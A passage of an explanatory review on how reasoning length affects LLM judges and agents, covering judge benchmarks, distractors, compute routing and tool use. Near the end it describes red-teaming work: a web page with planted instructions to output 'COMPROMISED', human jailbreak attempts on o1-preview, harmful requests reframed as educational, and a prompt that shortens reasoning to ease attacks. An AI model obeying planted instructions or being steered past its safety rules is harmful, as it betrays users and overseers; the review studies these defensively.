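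Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three small Qwen3 models (0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters) as judges on RewardBench. Each RewardBench prompt comes with a preferred and a rejected response. The models saw every pair in both orders, because the order often affects which response a judge prefers. The table gives the results for the largest model.

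| Category | No thinking | No thinking, with a rubric | Thinking | Compute for thinking, relative to none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 1.47× |
| Chat Hard | 60.1% | 68.9% | 78.8% | 1.87× |
| Safety | 84.2% | 95.3% | 87.7% | 1.50× |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 78.5% | 96.1% | 2.45× |

On average, thinking raised accuracy by 10.5 points and used 1.8 times as much compute. When the prompt instead included seven graded examples, accuracy rose by 4.5 points and compute use was about eight times as high. Giving the judge a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised accuracy by about 6 points and the judge's compute by a factor of 1.4.

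The Reasoning category consists of mathematics and code, where thinking lets the judge check the work. Chat Hard is closer to a judgment task, since the answers it compares differ subtly or pit style against correctness. Thinking corrected 22.5% of the verdicts there and changed 4.0% from right to wrong. Those 4.0% aren't necessarily cases of harmful overthinking, because the judge may never have reached the right verdict while thinking. Some would also change by chance, because both versions of the judge chose their words partly at random.

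The smallest judge's accuracy on Chat Hard rose only slightly, from 44.5% to 46.6%, still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

On the safety questions, a rubric helped the largest judge three times as much as thinking did. The rubrics describe a proper refusal and list which faults should count against a response, so they supply weights that a judge would otherwise have to guess, much as the example students did in the grade-prediction task. But Jayarao and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each part of the benchmark, so the rubrics may fit these labels better than new cases. The smallest judge did slightly worse with a rubric than without one.

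They also tested whether the 4-billion-parameter judge's verdicts stayed the same when they changed something that shouldn't affect them. The percentages are the share of verdicts that stayed the same.

| Change | No thinking | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order of the responses | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Claiming that 90% of people prefer one response | 86.6% | 91.8% |
| Naming the source, such as ChatGPT or a human expert | 91.2% | 93.2% |
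| Attributing a demographic identity to the source | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Adding an irrelevant remark about the source | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Making the rejected response wordier | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Thinking made the judge more consistent on average under all six changes, though on Chat Hard the judge became slightly more sensitive to the named source. These figures don't measure accuracy, since a consistent judge can still be wrong. The irrelevant remark, that one of the assistants volunteers at an animal shelter, gives the judge nothing to calculate, unlike the distractors that lowered accuracy so much in Gema and colleagues' counting task.

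Thinking also seems to help judges notice when something is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tests judges on omissions in AI-written clinical notes. On 151 pairs with the same prompt, one judge scored 0.546 with no reasoning effort and 0.669 with high effort, a gain of 0.123 (95% interval 0.059 to 0.189).

### Where thinking helps less

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, made a similar comparison with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on RewardBench and two other benchmarks. Thinking helped most with mathematics and code. It helped little, and sometimes lowered accuracy, on comparisons about safety or factual knowledge.

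Across Zhang and colleagues' whole evaluation, thinking raised the accuracy of the smallest judge from 70.0% to 78.4%, the 4-billion-parameter judge from 82.0% to 86.5%, and the 8-billion-parameter judge from 82.2% to 87.9%. They report that larger judges gain less from choosing well when to think, because they are already more accurate without thinking. But the benefit of thinking doesn't shrink steadily with size, since the 8-billion-parameter judge gained more than the 4-billion one.

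The prompt required the judge to give a short explanation before its verdict even when thinking was off. The experiment therefore partly compares brief reasoning with long reasoning, so the losses on safety and knowledge are more relevant to overthinking than results from an ordinary on-off test would be.

In one of their examples, two responses work out how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. Without thinking, the judge preferred the more detailed response, which had the wrong total. With thinking, it calculated the total itself (7 + 1 = 8) and chose the correct response.

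In another example, though, the judge chose the right response without thinking and the wrong one with it. The question was about testing a patient's sense of vibration with a tuning fork. In its thinking, the judge discussed which arm to test and why one frequency is better than another. Zhang and colleagues count such cases as reasoning that brings in irrelevant considerations. But the judge also wrote that a different option was the correct answer to the medical question, so it may simply have had the fact wrong, which shorter thinking wouldn't necessarily have fixed.

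### Ten-token verdicts

The strongest apparent evidence for quick verdicts comes from *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026), which tested 16 judges with up to 14 billion parameters. In the main experiment, a judge reads a question, the reference answer and a student model's solution, and decides whether the solution is correct. A program labels each solution by comparing its final answer with the reference.

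Thirteen of the judges were each tested with two token limits. With a limit of 10, the judge had to answer in a single word. With a limit of 8,192, it reasoned first, and Qwen3 models used their full thinking mode. The other three judges weren't tested with both limits because they always think, and would have used up 10 tokens before giving a verdict.

| Judge | GSM-Plus (arithmetic), 10 → 8,192 tokens | WinoGrande (pronouns), 10 → 8,192 tokens | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), 10 → 8,192 tokens |
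|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, 14B | 97.0% → 90.3% | 93.9% → 92.7% | 86.0% → 85.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.2% → 91.6% | 93.2% → 94.7% | 84.9% → 85.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 97.7% → 91.6% | 71.4% → 94.6% | 76.5% → 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.2% → 94.5% | 64.4% → 85.4% | 56.4% → 80.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.4% → 89.7% | 91.6% → 75.5% | 82.7% → 77.3% |

Eight of the 13 judges did better on mathematics with quick verdicts, and eight did better on general questions with reasoning. Laddha and colleagues conclude that whether reasoning helps depends on the structure of the task rather than the ability of the judge, but the results for individual judges don't support this well. On WinoGrande, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 23 points and lowered Llama 3.1 8B's by 16. For the two strongest judges, reasoning changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points on either general test in the table.

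The arithmetic results don't show much about judgment either. The prompt for quick verdicts told the judge to look only at the final answer, so it only had to check whether that number matched the reference it was given, as the program that produced the labels did. The two settings therefore differ in their instructions as well as in length, and some of the advantage of quick verdicts may come from the better instruction.

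Laddha and colleagues report that one small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, judged worse when it reasoned, falling from 96.0% to 85.5% on GSM-Plus. Its errors were concentrated in solutions with partly sound reasoning but a wrong final answer. It followed the student's plausible steps and accepted the conclusion. A judge that worked out the answer before reading the student's steps might avoid these errors even if its verdicts were just as long.

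The large gain on WinoGrande is also hard to interpret. The paper attributes it to the difficulty of working out what a pronoun refers to, but the judge already had the right answer. Qwen3-4B may instead have had trouble matching the student's answer to the reference in a single word.

Misleading instructions also influenced some judges more when they reasoned longer. When prompted to be strict, Phi-4-mini lost 1.4 points of accuracy with quick verdicts and 11.9 points with reasoning. But across six such personas, reasoning made three of the five judges tested more variable and two less variable.

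### Long thinking against moderate thinking

Laddha and colleagues tested nothing between 10 and 8,192 tokens, so their results can't show where extra reasoning stops helping. Two later papers come closer to testing overthinking because they vary how much the same judge thinks.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared how Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the same 200 proofs at its default setting, which used about 2,400 reasoning tokens per proof, and its high setting, which used about 10,400. The model's pass-or-fail verdicts agreed with the reference labels 84.0% of the time at both settings, while the cost rose from $7.07 to $28.61. Ten verdicts changed, five from right to wrong and five from wrong to right.

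Four times as much thinking therefore made no measurable difference, though the sample is small. Ten of the 200 verdicts changed, so the standard error of the difference is 1.6 percentage points, and a real gain or loss of about 3 points is still possible. The same paper found that gpt-oss-120b's agreement rose from 72% at minimal effort to 84% at its highest effort. Thinking too little made it a worse judge, but comparing these two settings can't show whether accuracy peaks between them.

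*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares default effort with low effort. Overall accuracy was 96.5% at default effort and 96.4% at low effort. Low effort was slightly worse on cases the paper classes as "nearly agree" (96.1% against 96.8%) and effectively tied with default effort on "ambiguous" cases (64.5% against 64.2%).

The contrast is larger for one of the judges, the open-weight model GLM-5.3. Lowering its effort raised errors on the "nearly agree" cases from 3 to 12 but reduced errors on the ambiguous ones from 56 to 50. This pattern would be expected if extra thinking helps on clear cases and hurts on ambiguous ones. But the accuracy figures imply only about 141 ambiguous cases per setting, so the six-error difference there could easily be chance.

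*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) reports that on one legal reasoning task, GPT-5 averaged 4,456 tokens on wrong answers and 3,081 on right ones. This is only a correlation, and the model was solving problems rather than grading answers.

So far, there is little evidence that judges do worse with long thinking than with moderate thinking. One reason may be that most of these grading tasks contain something to check, such as a calculation, a line of code or an omission. In grade prediction, by contrast, the model had to estimate how much sleep and exercise affect grades, and it had no way to check its estimate.

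The contract comparison contains both elements. The judge can check the termination date against the contract, and it would be more likely to miss the error with thinking turned off. It then has to decide how much clumsy prose counts against an accurate summary, and further thinking may not help with that. A moderate budget seems the best first choice. Very short verdicts are safest when the judge has an answer key and only needs to match a final answer to it.

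### When the labels are opinions

Laddha and colleagues also had their judges score writing from 1 to 5. One test used 1,600 article summaries that human experts had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Another used 80 conversations, with reference scores from two much larger language models. The researchers compared the judges' scores with the reference scores using rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

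| Judge | Correlation with human ratings of summaries | Correlation with large models' ratings of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.520 | 0.215 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 0.479 | 0.570 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.375 | 0.073 |
| Phi-4-mini-Reasoning | 0.325 | 0.372 |

Scores from the versions trained to think agreed slightly less with human scores and much more with the large models' scores. Phi-4-Reasoning's scores were also further from the human ones, with a typical error of about 1.4 points on the five-point scale, compared with 1.1 for Phi-4.

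Reasoning models may agree with other models partly because they share the same tendencies, in which case model-written labels would overstate the benefit of thinking. But the two tests also use different material, and a conversation may need more analysis than a summary. The thinking versions also had extra training, so thinking isn't the only difference between them and the non-thinking versions. All the judges had the same 8,192-token limit, so the experiment doesn't test whether shorter thinking would have brought any of them closer to the human ratings.

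A single accuracy or correlation score also doesn't show how divided people are. Suppose 60% of readers prefer one essay to another. Measured against the majority preference, a judge that picks that essay in all 20 attempts scores 100%, while a judge that picks it 12 times scores only 60%, even though its verdicts match the readers' split. If longer thinking made a judge give the same verdict more often, its accuracy could rise while it became a worse guide to what readers think. A fair test on essays or moral questions would vary one judge's thinking budget and compare the spread of its verdicts with the spread of human ones.

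### What routing changes

If thinking helps with only some comparisons, a router can decide when to turn it on. Zhang and colleagues built a router called RACER, which converts the prompt and both responses into lists of numbers that represent their content. A small neural network then chooses whether the judge should think. To train it, they ran judges with and without thinking on about 40,000 comparisons and recorded which verdicts were right and how many tokens each took.

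The router tries to get as many right verdicts as possible within an average budget. Leaving aside a term that keeps its choices slightly random, it turns thinking on when

gain in the chance of a right verdict > λ × extra cost

λ is a penalty on computation. Training raises it when the router exceeds its compute budget and lowers it when the router uses less than the budget. If λ were 0.02 and thinking added five times the computation of a quick verdict, the router would choose thinking only when it expected a gain of more than 10 percentage points.

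New comparisons may differ from the training data, so RACER also prepares for worse conditions. It gives extra weight to training examples that the judge got wrong, in proportion to

exp((average reward − reward) / τ)

where a right verdict has a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. With τ = 1, a wrong verdict counts about 2.7 times as much as a right one. A similar formula can give extra weight to expensive examples.

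Zhang and colleagues tested the two kinds of weighting separately. When the new comparisons needed less computation than the training data, extra weight on errors gave the highest accuracy. When they needed more, extra weight on examples that require more computation kept the router within its computation budget but made it less accurate than the other versions. On three benchmarks not used in training, the version that weights only errors beat the best of three other routers by 0.6 to 1.1 points, depending on the size of the judge.

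Routing can be more accurate than always reasoning, at a lower cost. In a test that paired Llama 3.1 8B with a version of it trained to reason, always reasoning gave 79.9% accuracy at 4.1 times the cost of never reasoning. RACER reached 80.9% at 2.9 times the cost of never reasoning, while random routing reached 76.1% at 3.2 times.

The judges couldn't decide for themselves when to think. When Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen3 models whether they needed to think about a comparison, the models answered yes more than 99% of the time. The question described thinking as working "carefully", which may have encouraged that answer, and a model trained to make the choice could do better.

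All of RACER's gain over constant thinking comes from avoiding thinking where it hurts accuracy. The router chooses between two fixed judges, so it doesn't improve the verdicts on comparisons it sends to the thinking judge. The average accuracy of verdicts reached with thinking can still rise, which may look like an improvement in the thinking itself. In an invented set of 100 comparisons, 60 involve checkable work, on which the judge is right 90% of the time with thinking. The other 40 are matters of taste, on which it is right 75% of the time with thinking and 80% without. Thinking about everything gives 84% accuracy. Thinking only about the checkable comparisons gives 86% overall, and the average accuracy of verdicts reached with thinking rises from 84% to 90% because they no longer include matters of taste.

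## What happens on tasks that need both long reasoning and good judgment?

Shortening a model's reasoning is hardest to justify when the task needs a lot of it. Suppose a lawyer gives a model 40 contracts and asks it to find the two that contradict each other. Assessing each contract takes 500 thinking tokens, so the whole job takes 20,000. Each of the 38 irrelevant contracts has a 2% chance of permanently misleading the model.

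In this invented example, the model processes all 38 irrelevant contracts without being misled 46% of the time (0.98³⁸). A cap of 10,000 tokens stops it after 20 contracts. It then processes fewer misleading contracts, but the chance that both relevant ones are among the 20 is only 24%, and its success rate falls to 17%. Without a cap, halving the chance that an irrelevant contract misleads the model would raise its success rate to 68%.

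Research over many documents and long tasks with tools often need both long reasoning and good judgment. The model can't do them briefly, and it has to keep deciding what is relevant.

### Distractors in documents and tool tasks

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven reasoning models on eleven datasets covering document search, reasoning, tool use and alignment. They ran each of 2,766 questions in four versions. One had no added text, and the others began with a random document, a random chat history or a hard distractor, which is text that resembles the question but doesn't help to answer it. The document-search datasets already included hard distractors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them for most of the other tests. Most distractors were longer than 12,000 tokens.

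The table shows some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores. Musique questions require facts from several passages. In TauBench-Retail, the model acts as a customer-service agent with tools for handling orders. BBQ tests for social bias.

| Test | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musique | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| TauBench-Retail | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
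| BBQ | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| GPQA | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |

Hard distractors lowered scores most on tasks where the model had to pick out the right information from the surrounding text. The score on AIME, where each problem contains everything needed to solve it, fell by only 4.5 points, although the AIME distractors were also shorter.

Lee and colleagues report that the seven models' average scores fell by 30% to 81% with hard distractors. These averages are harmonic means of the eleven scores, which one very low score can dominate. The 81% loss is for a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, whose score on TauBench-Retail fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The losses are smaller but still large with an ordinary average, at 45% for the DeepSeek model and 29% instead of 38% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

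### When longer responses start to do worse

Lee and colleagues also sampled five responses to each question and ranked them by length, as Gema and colleagues did in their natural setup. Without distractors, longer responses did better on Musique and TauBench-Retail and worse on BBQ and BBEH-Mini, a set of difficult reasoning questions. With hard distractors, longer responses did worse for every model and benchmark in the comparison.

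The reversal on Musique and TauBench-Retail matters most here because these tasks normally benefit from long reasoning. But the models chose how long to reason, so confusion could also explain this result. A distractor that misleads an attempt early could make it both long and wrong.

Another of the paper's results fits that explanation. The more closely a distractor resembled the question, the more the models wrote and the less accurate they were, but longer distractors didn't produce longer responses. The models apparently wrote more because they mistook the similar text for useful information, so the distractors probably caused both the extra length and many of the errors.

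Lee and colleagues then gave the models tools such as a document retriever and a calculator. With these tools, the models did better than they had alone when there were no distractors, but worse with each of the three kinds of distractor. Lee and colleagues suggest that the agents rely too heavily on what their tools return and carry early mistakes into later steps. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate them from other possible causes.

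### Rewarding the model for finding the right passage

Prompting the models to search the text more carefully made little difference for two of the three that Lee and colleagues trained. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, made those two much worse. Reinforcement learning worked better.

The paper's method, Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE), adds a reward for identifying useful information. The model has to quote or paraphrase the helpful passage in a marked part of its reasoning. A second model compares this text with a known reference and gives a reward if they match. The table shows average scores with hard distractors.

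| Model | Untrained | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Reward for the answer | Answer reward and RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek 8B | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

RARE added about two points to each model's score. For the two smaller models, the ordinary answer reward had already produced most of the improvement. With random documents, RARE's true gain for Qwen3-4B was about 6.5 points. The paper reports a rise in the average from 38.1 to 55.5, but the eleven scores behind the 55.5 have a harmonic mean of only 44.7.

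Unlike a length penalty, RARE trains the judgment that fails on these tasks. During training, the share of reasoning chains that followed a distractor fell, and the trained models also did better on questions without distractors. This suggests that their judgment improved, but the comparison doesn't hold reasoning length fixed, so some of the gain could come from shorter reasoning that gave the models fewer chances to go wrong.

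The method also needs a trainer who knows which passage is helpful. For the 40 contracts, the trainer could mark the two clauses that conflict, but there is no passage to mark when the question is how much clumsy prose should count against an accurate summary.

### Agents that plan instead of acting

An agent can often check an idea by acting on it, for example by running a test. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied agents that reason about what would happen instead of acting to find out. They use "overthinking" to mean this neglect of feedback, not a large number of thinking tokens.

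Researchers had 19 models work on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and looked for three patterns. Some agents kept planning without making progress, some issued several dependent actions at once without waiting to see whether the first had worked, and some ended the task because they had predicted the outcome without checking it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the record of each attempt and scored these tendencies from 0 to 10, without being told whether the attempt had solved the problem. Its scores correlated strongly with those of four experts on a sample of 20 attempts.

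Attempts with higher scores tended to fail more often. Cuadron and colleagues used this to choose between attempts by OpenAI's o1.

| Method | Problems solved | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, low effort | 21.0% | $400 |
| Two low-effort attempts, keep the lower score | 27.3% | $800 |
| Three low-effort attempts, keep the lowest score | 30.3% | $1,200 |
| One attempt, high effort | 29.1% | $1,400 |

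Choosing at random between two low-effort attempts would solve about 21% on average, so the score does help identify successful attempts. But this doesn't show that neglecting feedback caused the failures, because the judge read the whole record, which could contain other signs of success, such as a test the agent ran and passed. Choosing the better attempt also doesn't make the model less likely to produce a bad one.

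Lowering o1's reasoning effort didn't make it more likely to check its ideas, which is evidence against simply thinking less as a remedy. Its overthinking score was slightly higher at low effort than at high effort, 2.77 against 2.43. Cuadron and colleagues describe this as a 35% difference, but their figures give 14%.

A better connection to the tools may have helped more. With o1's built-in function calling, a structured way for a model to request an action, the high-effort agent solved 47.7% of problems instead of 29.1%, and its overthinking score fell to 1.05. Cuadron and colleagues doubt that function calling explains the whole gain, because it raised o1's score only from 36% to 41% on a separate test of tool use. This is early evidence from models released before February 2025. More recent agent results in *Lost in the Noise* point to a risk, since an agent that consults its tools more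 often can also take in more misleading text.

### When a model should hand work to a tool

Some long tasks require a model to keep exact track of something that changes at every step. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested this with puzzles in which the model rearranges a row of items by swapping neighbours. A puzzle's depth is the smallest number of swaps that solves it.

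Guo and colleagues define a model's deterministic horizon as the depth at which its unaided accuracy falls below 50%. Across twelve models, the horizon ranged from 19 to 31. On puzzles deeper than 20, the models solved 17% to 42% by reasoning alone and 76% to 94% with access to an exact solver. The solver helped at every depth, including depths short of the horizon. A user who needs 95% reliability reaches the limit much sooner, at about two steps for GPT-4o according to the paper's formula.

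Guo and colleagues propose that each step becomes more error-prone as the chain grows, because the model's attention spreads over more text and it retrieves the current state less reliably. For GPT-4o, they estimate the chance of an error at step d as

error = 0.02 + 0.001 × d

so the risk is 3% at step 10 and 7% at step 50. They contrast this with *When More Is Less* (2026), which attributes failure to accumulated errors whose rate depends on how hard each step is. In the simplest version of that account, a step's position in the chain makes no difference.

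The two accounts predict different curves. The table compares the formula with a constant error of 3.1% per step, which also gives 50% accuracy at a depth of 22.

| Depth | Error grows with each step | Constant error | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77% | 73% | 78% |
| 30 | 34% | 39% | 34% |
| Around 50 | 10% | 21% | Below 10% beyond 50 |

GPT-4o's results follow the growing-error curve more closely, as expected, since Guo and colleagues fitted the formula to them. A statistical test also favours growing errors over a constant rate. However, a row of eight items never needs more than 28 swaps, so the deepest puzzles must use rows of 12 or 16. Longer rows may make each step harder, which would produce a similar curve even if attention didn't decline.

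The direct evidence about attention is also limited. Attention became more spread out as reasoning chains grew longer, but Guo and colleagues calculate that this accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors. The rest would have to come from a change they didn't measure separately.

They also tried to distinguish between the accounts with a training experiment. They reasoned that if hard steps were the main problem, training on ideal solutions should raise accuracy by at least 5 points. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 such solutions raised it by 0.9 points. But they chose the 5-point threshold themselves rather than taking it from *When More Is Less*, and a larger model or training set might have produced a larger gain.

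These results don't establish the paper's broader claim that extended reasoning causes the failure. Deeper puzzles are different, harder problems, so the decline with depth doesn't show what happens when a model thinks longer about the same puzzle. When Guo and colleagues asked for longer reasoning on the same puzzles, accuracy rose by about one point, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

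The practical advice is still sound. A model that has to compare 40 termination dates can pass them to a program, which will compare them without missing any. But the program can't decide which clauses count as termination clauses or whether an unusual one matters. Guo and colleagues limit their theory to exact tracking and make no prediction about open-ended work, so the horizon is weak evidence of how long a model's judgment stays reliable.

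### More reasoning can also protect a model

Some of the strongest evidence for longer reasoning comes from attempts to mislead models. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how much the models reasoned. In one test, the model had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions to output "COMPROMISED". As the model reasoned more, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings.

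They also asked 40 people to break o1-preview's safety rules by hand. The testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts to succeed at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. Attacks that had worked at a different level succeeded 36% of the time when tried at the lowest level and 19% when tried at the highest.

These planted instructions are also irrelevant text, yet longer reasoning helped the models resist them, probably because the instructions had nothing to do with the question and the correct response was clear. A hard distractor in *Lost in the Noise*, by contrast, looks like part of the question, and the model has to work out that it isn't.

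Zaremba and colleagues found a similar divide. More reasoning gave no clear protection when requests for harmful help were ambiguous. An attacker could remove the obvious bad intent, for example by asking for an educational comparison of privacy tools, and the model would answer. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and the model's rules rather than weak resistance. Still, more reasoning didn't settle where an unclear rule should apply.

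Later work partly confirms that longer reasoning makes models more robust. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same effect in smaller open models such as Qwen3, but when the intermediate reasoning was exposed, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation helps most when a model is already fairly robust, and that even light training on attacked data can increase the benefit. If the same holds for ordinary distractors, training a model to recognise irrelevant text would help it benefit more from longer reasoning, while longer reasoning alone might do little for a model that can't recognise such text.

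### What each remedy does to long work

A length penalty discourages text about a twenty-first contract as much as it discourages a needless check. L1's lower accuracy on hard questions, described earlier, shows how much harm too little thinking can do. Penalties that relax on difficult questions would cut less of the necessary work. But if the training problems contain no distractors, the reward doesn't train the model to recognise irrelevant documents, and the model would still be weak at this while reading more material.

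Hard caps have the clearest problem. A model reviewing a set of contracts may be cut off before it reaches the decisive one, and the user may not know. A generous cap avoids this, but irrelevant material can still distract the model along the way. Effort settings are more flexible, though o1 solved fewer software problems at low effort than at high effort. Adaptive thinking adds a risk when someone other than the user controls part of the input. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini think less, which made it easier to attack. They note that a monitor could at least flag unusually short reasoning.

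Early exit stops the reasoning once a convincing answer appears. Suppose the real conflict is between contracts 9 and 31, but the model first notices an apparent conflict between 5 and 12. Its provisional answer may stay the same from contract 12 to 30, which would satisfy most stopping rules based on agreement or confidence. A stopping rule for this task should also check whether the model has read all the contracts. That would prevent a premature answer but require the model to read the other distractors.

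Dividing the work could reduce the problem without skipping any of it. The model could extract the relevant clauses from each contract separately, and a program could compare the dates. No single chain of thought would have to cover all 40 contracts, and a person could check each extraction. The model might still leave out an unusual clause that turns out to matter, in which case the program's comparison would not include it.
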